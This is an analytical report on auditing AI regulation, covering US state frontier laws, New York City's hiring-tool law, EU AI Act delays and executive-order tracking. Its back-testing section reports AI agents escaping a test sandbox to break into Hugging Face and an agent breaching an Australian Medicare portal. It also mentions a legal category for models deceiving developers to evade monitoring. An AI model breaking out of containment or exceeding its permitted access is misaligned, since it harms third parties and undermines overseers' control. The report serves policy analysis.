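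As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. November's midterm elections changed the likelihood of preemption but did not settle whether it will pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but need a bill that can survive a veto from a president who prefers light ones. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms, though a federal standard could follow.

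The effects of a successful challenge would depend greatly on which law was struck down. This table shows how many of the three states impose each duty on large frontier developers.

| Duty in force | December 2026 | January 2028, no change | January 2028, Illinois law struck down | January 2028, Congress preempts all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Report serious incidents | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
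| Undergo an independent audit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the Illinois law, frameworks and incident reports would still be covered, but the only audit requirement would be gone. Federal preemption would empty every cell unless the federal statute replaced the state duties with its own. Under a three-year ban like the one in the June draft, the cells could fill again when the ban expired, so the auditor also needs to record the expiry date.

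The states' laws also include a gentler solution. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. If a federal standard no longer qualifies, New York's office must withdraw its recognition, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers would then have to meet the state duty again, a fallback that would not exist if the state law were preempted.

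The federal government may create its own channel for reporting incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defense official in charge of designing the process. Until that process exists, nobody can say whether it would count as equivalent or add another report.

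### The cost of overlap and the case for it

The executive order's main argument is that companies, especially start-ups, can't cope with 50 different sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the same argument, calling the patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and asking for a single preemptive statute.

The three frontier laws are a poor example of this problem because they have nearly the same content, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The total number of state AI laws is also a poor measure of burden. The 276 enacted bills in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* include state budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

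*AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, another free-market group, gives a stronger example. In 2025 California required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom then asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect, citing "unintended consequences" and threats to users' privacy. By then, the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. States that copy one another's laws can therefore spread a mistake before the original state corrects it.

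The history of audit requirements is the best evidence that overlap between laws protects people. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but the final law omits it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the omission to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois then enacted its own requirement. If a single national legislature had been responsible, the idea would have failed at the first attempt.

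Several enforcers can also make up for one another's failures. If three attorneys general each miss a given violation 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if an incident falls outside a definition that all three laws share, all three will miss it every time. Copied laws therefore protect well against an idle or underfunded enforcer, but they offer almost no protection against a gap in the copied text, such as the missing duty to report near misses. If a court rejected one state's wording, the other states' laws would also be at risk.

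The balance could shift again if California adds its own audit. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the governor proposed mandatory third-party oversight in November, along with baseline safety standards and the power to order emergency shutdowns. If Illinois accepted a report from California's auditor, the two audit requirements would be duplicates, and if one were lost, the other would still apply. If each state insisted on its own auditor, developers would pay for two audits, and the second would be worth its cost only if it found problems that the first had missed.

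## Finding duties that cannot be enforced, in statutes and executive orders

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify employees when they use AI for certain employment decisions. The statute leaves the timing, content and delivery of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, which had postponed its rules as of June, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer that gives no notice clearly breaks the law, but one that adds a line to its staff handbook can't be sure whether it has complied, and the department would struggle to prove a violation until the rules exist. A coverage table records the duty whether or not anyone can enforce it, so an auditor has to check enforceability by examining the clause and then the people who are supposed to act on it.

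### Seven questions for each clause

The questions below apply to one clause at a time, because neighbouring clauses often get different answers. The example of unconscionable practices comes from WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's account of the city's consumer agency.

| Question | What to find out | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | The date on which this clause starts to apply | Connecticut's new notice rules for hiring tools start on October 1, 2027 |
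| Who has to comply? | A person or class of persons that the clause identifies | "Hiring software shall be tested for bias" (invented) doesn't say who must test it |
| Is the conduct definite? | Whether a court could tell compliance from breach | Illinois has not defined an adequate notice |
| Can anyone detect a breach? | Which records, inspections or complaints would reveal it | A job applicant can't see how much weight an employer gives to a software score |
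| Who may act? | The agency, prosecutor or victim with the power to do so | Victims can't sue under Texas's AI statute |
| With what penalty, staff and money? | The range of fines, and the enforcer's budget and caseload | A first violation of New York City's hiring-tool law costs at most $500 |
| Does it wait for a rule or standard? | Whether that text exists yet | New York City's agency must complete a rulemaking before it can challenge an "unconscionable" trade practice |

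A duty cannot be enforced if it does not yet apply, binds nobody in particular or has no enforcer. A clear duty that is in force can be enforced, but it goes unenforced if its enforcer is idle or underfunded. The legislature has to fix the first problem by amending the text, whereas a mayor can address the second by hiring investigators. If an audit reports both as "weak enforcement", readers cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

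Whether a breach can be detected is harder to judge, because an official who can demand the company's records may easily prove a breach that outsiders can't see. The auditor therefore has to check the enforcer's powers before calling a breach undetectable. A statute that is waiting for rules may still be partly enforceable. The Illinois statute's ban on AI that has the effect of discriminating in covered employment decisions, for example, does not depend on the missing notice rules.

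### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's law is a good case for the checklist because researchers have studied both the employers' compliance and the agency's enforcement. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that uses such a tool has four main duties:

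- to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it;
- to post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool;
- to tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess;
- to explain within 30 days of a written request what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, if this is not already on its website.

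The audit compares how often the tool gives different groups a favourable result. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it may be breaching general discrimination law.

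The statute's effective date of January 1, 2023 is the wrong one to use in an audit of practice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection delayed enforcement twice while writing the rules and did not begin it until July 5, 2023.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

Under the definition of "substantially assist or replace" in the department's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

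Suppose a company ranks applicants on a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, because the score then no longer outweighs the others. The software is the same in both cases, and an applicant with a low score may be rejected either way. Only the company knows which weights it uses.

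Wright and colleagues describe the consequences in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

A missing document has at least seven possible explanations, so the researchers refuse to report that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The table below lists the explanations, with the answer that the law's text suggests for each.

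| Why the student found nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | Not for that reason, but it must still post its audit |
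| It posted the documents where few people would look | Perhaps, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a researcher can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. If the aim was to keep unaudited software away from applicants, the law worked in that case, although the only visible result was that the company posted nothing on its website.

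The sample is limited to employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates, plus large internship providers and companies already known to have posted audits, so the 5% isn't an estimate for all employers in the city. A broader search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit posted up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software scores people, so these two percentages don't measure non-compliance either.

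The search took Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of the audits. Employers sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, overwriting it. Anyone trying to prove that a company had used a tool with an expired audit would then need a saved copy of the old one. A duty to file each audit with the department would solve this without adding to the auditors' work.

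### Reasons to keep a bad audit private

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so the low count may not mean that the tools are fair.

The incentives make this plausible. A rejected applicant or a federal agency can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination case. The fine for failing to publish is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught (an invented figure), its expected fine is less than $5,500, which may be below the cost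 of the audit.

That maximum covers one continuing violation. The statute also treats each failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation, so a company that processes thousands of applicants could owe far more if someone brought a case. If each of 1,000 missing notices counted as a later violation, the fines could reach $1.5 million.

Even a posted audit may reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. The rules also let employers leave out people whose sex or race is unknown. In the city's worked example, 48% of 1,390 men and 47% of 1,181 women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.979, and another 250 people are left out for this reason. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 39% and the ratio to 0.81.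 That is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push the impact ratios of real tools below four-fifths.

### Two years of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The main figures appear in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. This doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies were breaking the law, because these are potential breaches and one company could account for several.

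The choice of companies matters more than the totals. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The department was checking companies that had tried to comply, so a review like this can find badly done audits but cannot identify employers that posted nothing.

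Apart from that review, the department relied on complaints. It received only two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One explanation is that complaints got lost. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

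Better call routing would not fix the deeper problem with relying on complaints. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit or notice. Applicants can do so only if they know the employer used a tool, which they are supposed to learn from the notice. An employer that sends no notice therefore removes the most likely source of a complaint about it, so the low number of complaints is almost no evidence that employers are complying.

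The department disagreed, telling the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These recommendations were the most likely to uncover employers that post nothing.

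### Unenforced, for the most part

Sources differ on whether the department could have done more under the law as written. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no proactive powers to investigate or demand evidence. The Comptroller's audit, as Timko and Schmidt summarise it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. Both statements may be right, because they may refer to different texts. Local Law 144 itself contains no power to demand documents, but WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena authority. The city's lawyers can also go to court to have a violation corrected.

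If that authority extends to hiring tools, an investigator can ask a company for the weights it gives to each criterion and determine whether the law applies. The duties to audit, post and notify would then be enforceable, but the city barely enforced them for two years. The employer's discretion over scope makes each case slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Applicants have no comparable power, and the law gives them no new right to sue, although it preserves any right they already had.

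In 2026 the enforcing department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff and better technical capabilities. A new research and analytics division should help with investigations that depend on data. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine described a strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council separately ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

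A law firm that sells compliance advice has a reason to make the threat of enforcement sound serious, and calling enforcement a priority doesn't show that any cases have been brought. Better evidence would be investigations opened without a complaint, subpoenas concerning hiring tools, and penalties collected. If those appear while the text of Local Law 144 stays the same, staff and leadership were the main obstacle. If the new investigators open cases and lose them over the definition of a tool, the council needs to rewrite the definition.

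### European duties that have not started

The EU's AI Act has been law since 2024, but many of its strictest duties do not yet apply. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The EU postponed these duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review.

| Systems | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Can anyone enforce the duties in December 2026? |
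|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | No |

An auditor who scores the Act's text will find detailed duties, named duty-holders and large fines. On Franklin's scale, such a duty gets the top score of 3 even though it will not apply for another year. If each record includes the duty's start date, the auditor can report two figures, one for the law in force and one for the law due to apply later.

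The delay will also have effects after 2027. Systems already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties start generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies who benefits from this grace period. A vendor that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid duties that would bind a competitor who releases one a month later. The auditor should count these older systems before treating December 2027 as the date applicants gain protection.

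Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain uses and its duties on providers of general-purpose models, so the Act as a whole is not suspended. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus created new prohibitions and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement.

### Missing standards and a voluntary code

Legislators postponed the high-risk requirements so that companies would first have the necessary standards, specifications and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard can turn that requirement into tests that a company runs and records.

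A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A regulator can still challenge the company but has to overcome that presumption.

The duty does not legally depend on the standard. A company may prove in another way that its system is accurate enough, and a court can interpret "appropriate" as courts interpret "reasonable". A missing standard therefore makes the duty more expensive to meet and violations harder to prosecute, but it doesn't void the duty. The case for delay is strongest for small companies, which can't easily pay for their own legal and technical analysis. The case against it is that applicants and borrowers bear the risk in the meantime, and companies benefit when standards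 are late.

The duties will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are unfinished, unless legislators move the date again. For each requirement, an auditor can record whether the Official Journal lists a standard, and leave the entry blank if there is only a draft, since a draft creates no presumption of conformity.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models has even less legal force. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help providers meet duties that began to apply the following month. Under the Act, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

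Duties should therefore be scored from the Act, with the code recorded as evidence about them. If the code describes a particular test for dangerous capabilities, a developer does not break the law merely by skipping it. The Commission would have to show that the developer breached the Act, for instance its requirement to evaluate the most powerful models with protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Commission or a court may rely on the code when deciding what the state of the art is.

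### Turning an executive order into a list

Most instructions in an executive order go to agencies. The president can replace an official who ignores one, but outsiders have little recourse because orders normally end with a clause saying that they create no right enforceable in court against the government. An agency can therefore miss a deadline without legal consequence, and publicity may be the only pressure on it.

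To check whether agencies have done what an order says, an auditor can convert it into a list:

1. Copy each sentence that tells someone to do something, and split sentences that contain several tasks.
2. Name the agency or official responsible, and the one in charge if there are several.
3. Convert the deadline into a calendar date.
4. Decide what would prove completion before searching for it.
5. Record the proof and its date, or record that none is public.
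6. Note whether a later order has changed or withdrawn the instruction.

President Trump's AI policy order of January 23, 2025, shows why each entry matters. It directs several White House advisers to write an action plan and to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack.

| Instruction | Who | Deadline | Public proof |
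|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an AI action plan to the president | The advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security | July 22, 2025 (180 days) | The White House published a plan on July 23, 2025 |
| Revise two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | The White House budget office | March 24, 2025 (60 days) | Replacements dated April 3, 2025 |
| Review all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 | The same advisers, with agency heads | "Immediately" | The order requires none |

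The budget office was ten days late. The advisers may have been on time, because they had to submit the plan to the president by July 22, not publish it. The third instruction is probably the most important for anyone who wants to know which Biden-era policies remain, but it is the hardest to check because it has no deadline and requires no public report. An auditor can only look for its effects, one agency at a time.

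### How far agencies carried out the Biden order

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes a list of this kind for Executive Order 14110. The list has 150 separate requirements, each assessed using public information. The Stanford team had used a similar method in 2022 to assess earlier orders and legislation.

Stanford HAI researchers concluded that the government had made significant and swift progress. In one round of checks on 69 requirements, they verified 11 as in progress and could not find conclusive evidence for claims that another nine were complete. That leaves 49, or 71%, that these outside researchers could confirm as complete.

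The nine unconfirmed requirements should not be counted as failures, because an agency may have finished a task without reporting it, or announced something close to the task. Only a few agencies published clear and timely updates, and the White House's fact sheets listed some completed activities that did not match any requirement in the order. A tracker therefore needs a separate label for "claimed but unconfirmed". Counting those nine as complete would raise the rate by 13 points, to 84%, based only on the government's claims.

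Choosing an easier sample can also raise the completion rate. GAO examined 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and talent, chosen partly because they were due before the end of March 2024 and had implications for the whole government. That is a sensible way to check early progress, but the first deadlines in an order often concern appointments, plans and guidance, so the completion rate for these tasks poorly predicts the rate for later ones.

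An agency can also complete an instruction without reducing a risk. If an order tells an agency to write guidance on testing AI, the guidance is the proof of completion, even if nobody follows it. An auditor who wants to know whether agencies test their systems needs a second list of instructions, drawn from the guidance, with its own deadlines and proof. Another Stanford study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examined both the order and the budget office's memorandum on how agencies should carry it out. It appeared on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump revoked the order.

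### After the revocation

The revocation also ended the tracking. According to a note on the tracker, Stanford HAI will no longer update it, and the implementation statuses last changed on June 18, 2024. The public record therefore has no statuses for the order's final seven months, and an auditor who cites the tracker as the final result will miss anything agencies completed in that time.

Revoking an order cancels its instructions, but it does not automatically undo what agencies have already produced. Whether each product remains in effect depends on its legal basis.

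| What the order had led to | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|
| A task that no agency had finished | The instruction lapses, unless another law requires the same task |
| A finished report | The report still exists, but the order no longer requires anyone to act on it |
| Guidance to agencies | It stays until the office that issued it withdraws or replaces it |
| A regulation | It stays until the agency repeals it, normally through a new rulemaking |
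| A text that a statute refers to | The statute keeps its legal effect |

The budget office's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI replaced the Biden-era one but kept some of its duties. It still requires chief AI officers and special precautions for AI uses with serious consequences, which it renamed "high-impact". An auditor who deleted every duty linked to the revoked order would have missed the duties that survived.

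NIST also developed its voluntary profile for generative AI under Executive Order 14110. The profile can protect a company from liability under Texas's AI statute, and the order's revocation did not remove that protection.

Duties based in statute also survived. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), published eight months after the revocation, identified 94 AI requirements that apply to or affect the whole federal government. They come from executive orders, related guidance and laws, including the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. One requires the General Services Administration to create an AI center of excellence, and another requires agencies to publish an AI strategy. The report also found ten executive-branch groups with a role in overseeing federal AI use.

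The difference between GAO's 94 requirements and Stanford's 150 doesn't measure how much the revocation removed, because the two lists cover different things. Stanford listed every requirement in a single order, including tasks for one agency, whereas GAO listed only government-wide requirements but drew them from many sources. Measuring what the revocation removed would require checking whether a statute, a later order or current guidance still imposes each of Stanford's 150 requirements.

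The same list works for newer directives. For instance, the December 2025 order against state AI laws gave the Commerce Department 90 days for its review, so the review was due in March 2026. A published review would prove that the department had carried out the instruction.

For directives to companies, an auditor should also record the source of the power to enforce them. Officials can tell developers to disclose incidents immediately, as the White House task force did in October, but they can punish a developer that refuses only if a statute or a contract with the developer allows it. Until the auditor finds that authority, the directive should count as a request and get no score for enforcement.

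## Checking the map against incidents

If a cell in a coverage table contains a duty, someone should have had a legal obligation when that risk became a real event. Auditors can check this with a back-test, working out what the law required of each party at the time of past incidents. Unlike the British chatbot scenarios, which tested the law on invented harms, a back-test also shows what regulators and courts did.

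### From an incident to a duty

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a period and draw incidents at random from those that happened in it.
2. For each incident, list the duties in force at that place on that date, including duties in general law.
3. Identify whom each duty bound, and whether that party caused the harm or could have prevented it.
4. Decide whether the party breached the duty.
5. Record what followed, such as an investigation, a penalty or nothing at all.

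The people who check the incidents should not have seen the coverage table, or they may look harder for the duties it lists. Suppose they check 40 incidents in an invented country and then compare their findings with the table.

| | A duty applied | No duty applied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table shows a duty | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Table shows a gap | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The table showed a duty for 30 incidents, and one actually applied in 18 of them, or 60%. With so few incidents, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. The 12 wrong predictions are the most useful result, because each has a cause that the auditors can look up. The law may have taken effect too late, bound a different party, or set a threshold that the system did not reach. The two incidents in the bottom left cell probably involve general law that the table left out.

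The 18 incidents in which a duty applied should be split further by whether the duty-holder obeyed the law. If it did and the harm happened anyway, the duty was too weak or addressed the wrong conduct. If it didn't and nobody acted, the problem is enforcement.

### Incidents that reach the press

The two best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. People submit reports to the database, mostly news articles, and editors group the reports about one event under a single entry. The OECD monitor uses software to find events in news coverage, and it includes hazards, events that could have led to harm. Auditors should sample events rather than articles, since one famous deepfake can produce hundreds of articles.

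Both collections depend on what journalists find out and think worth reporting. A job applicant rejected by biased software will rarely know it, and a developer can keep quiet about a failure in its own tests. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A database built on public reports could therefore have included at most about a third of them.

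This bias can make a law's coverage look better than it is. Journalists are more likely to report an incident that kills someone, and some reporting duties apply only if someone dies or is injured. So the incidents that are easiest to find are also the most likely to trigger those duties.

Late disclosure causes a similar problem. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system in June 2026, but the public learned of it only in September. A sample of June's incidents drawn in August would have missed it.

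### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it had been in force for six months. A coverage table would show this reporting duty, so a reader would expect it to have applied to the break-in.

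Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Under the definition that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues found this gap for near misses in the law's text.

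KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad. The exclusion applies to a separate category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It covers tests designed to provoke such deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A lawyer could argue that the escape falls in the deception category, which requires no injury, but would have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI and that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. An auditor should record the official reading and note that no court has ruled on it.

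SB 53 also requires some reporting when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials might learn from a summary that a developer's containment is weak, but the summary need not describe any particular break-in.

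California sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards.

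General and AI-specific law partly overlap here. A business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaches another statute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the same conduct might breach SB 53 if those policies are part of OpenAI's framework. A back-test should therefore score the duty to follow a framework separately from the duty to report.

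General law also let the state investigate. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information at the end of September, about seven weeks before the suit. The state complains that OpenAI replied mostly with public material and redacted messages.

The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, which is small compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. The orders the state wants are likely to matter more than the penalties, because they would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

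*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. After the break-in, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Goryachev, an AI commentator.

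Other states also turned to general law. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a letter that a coalition of attorneys general sent to OpenAI on August 4. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection, data-privacy, and other statutes.

Criminal law is harder to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it had deliberately done the same thing. That federal statute punishes intentional or knowing access. OpenAI told its models to hack, but only within a closed test, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the attack on Hugging Face.

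For this incident, a table of AI statutes would have shown a reporting duty that did not apply and left out both laws cited in the caption of the state's complaint.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

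Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, so a duty to notify could come only from general law. The Privacy Act requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. Australia's critical-infrastructure law requires the operators of certain assets to report serious cyber incidents. Both duties apply to the victim of a break-in. OpenAI neither held the data nor ran the portal, so neither law would have required it to report what its agent had done.

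Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could not report a breach it did not know about. Even after it knew, the Privacy Act's duty to report probably did not apply. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information, patient-level records or credentials.

Although OpenAI is based in California, SB 53 would not have required a report of this breach either, because nobody died or was injured. The next table compares the actual dates with two deadlines from the American state laws, as if a report had been required. Both deadlines are counted from August 12, by which time OpenAI had documented the incident.

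| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | August 12 | 54 |
| *72-hour deadline would expire* | August 15 | 57 |
| *15-day deadline would expire* | August 27 | 69 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | September 19 | 92 |

A 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks. Neither would have shortened the longest part of the delay, the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because both deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident. Only a duty to monitor agents or review their records could have shortened that part.

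A law could also have shortened the last nine days by naming an official recipient. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found the message a day and a half later. They then spent several days confirming the flaw before alerting other parts of the government.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI accepted some of the criticism, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new internal controls on agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

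A table of Australian AI law would have passed this test because it would have correctly shown a gap. A table that included general law might have failed, because the Privacy Act imposes a strict duty to notify people of data breaches, and a scorer who did not check who holds that duty could easily have marked the cell as covered.

### Harms that leave no record

These cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can reveal faults in a map but cannot show how common those faults are. A random sample of recorded incidents could show that, but it would still miss the harms that a law prevented. Suppose a duty to test hiring software stops 90 of 100 discriminatory tools from reaching the market. Only the other ten can cause incidents, so a back-test of those incidents would make an effective law look like a failure.

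Harms that have not yet occurred leave no record either. If AI has caused no mass-casualty attack in three years, and such attacks occur independently at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as one a year at the 95% confidence level. The record is even less informative if AI systems have become more capable during those years. An auditor has to assess duties that address such harms from the text of the law and tests of the systems.

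Slow harms are another blind spot. Concentration of power, for example, may grow over years without any single event that a database could record.

### Comparing places with and without the law

If incidents fall after a law takes effect, the law may not be the cause. In August, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. If its agents break out less often in 2027, the reason may be those measures rather than California's suit, which came almost three months later.

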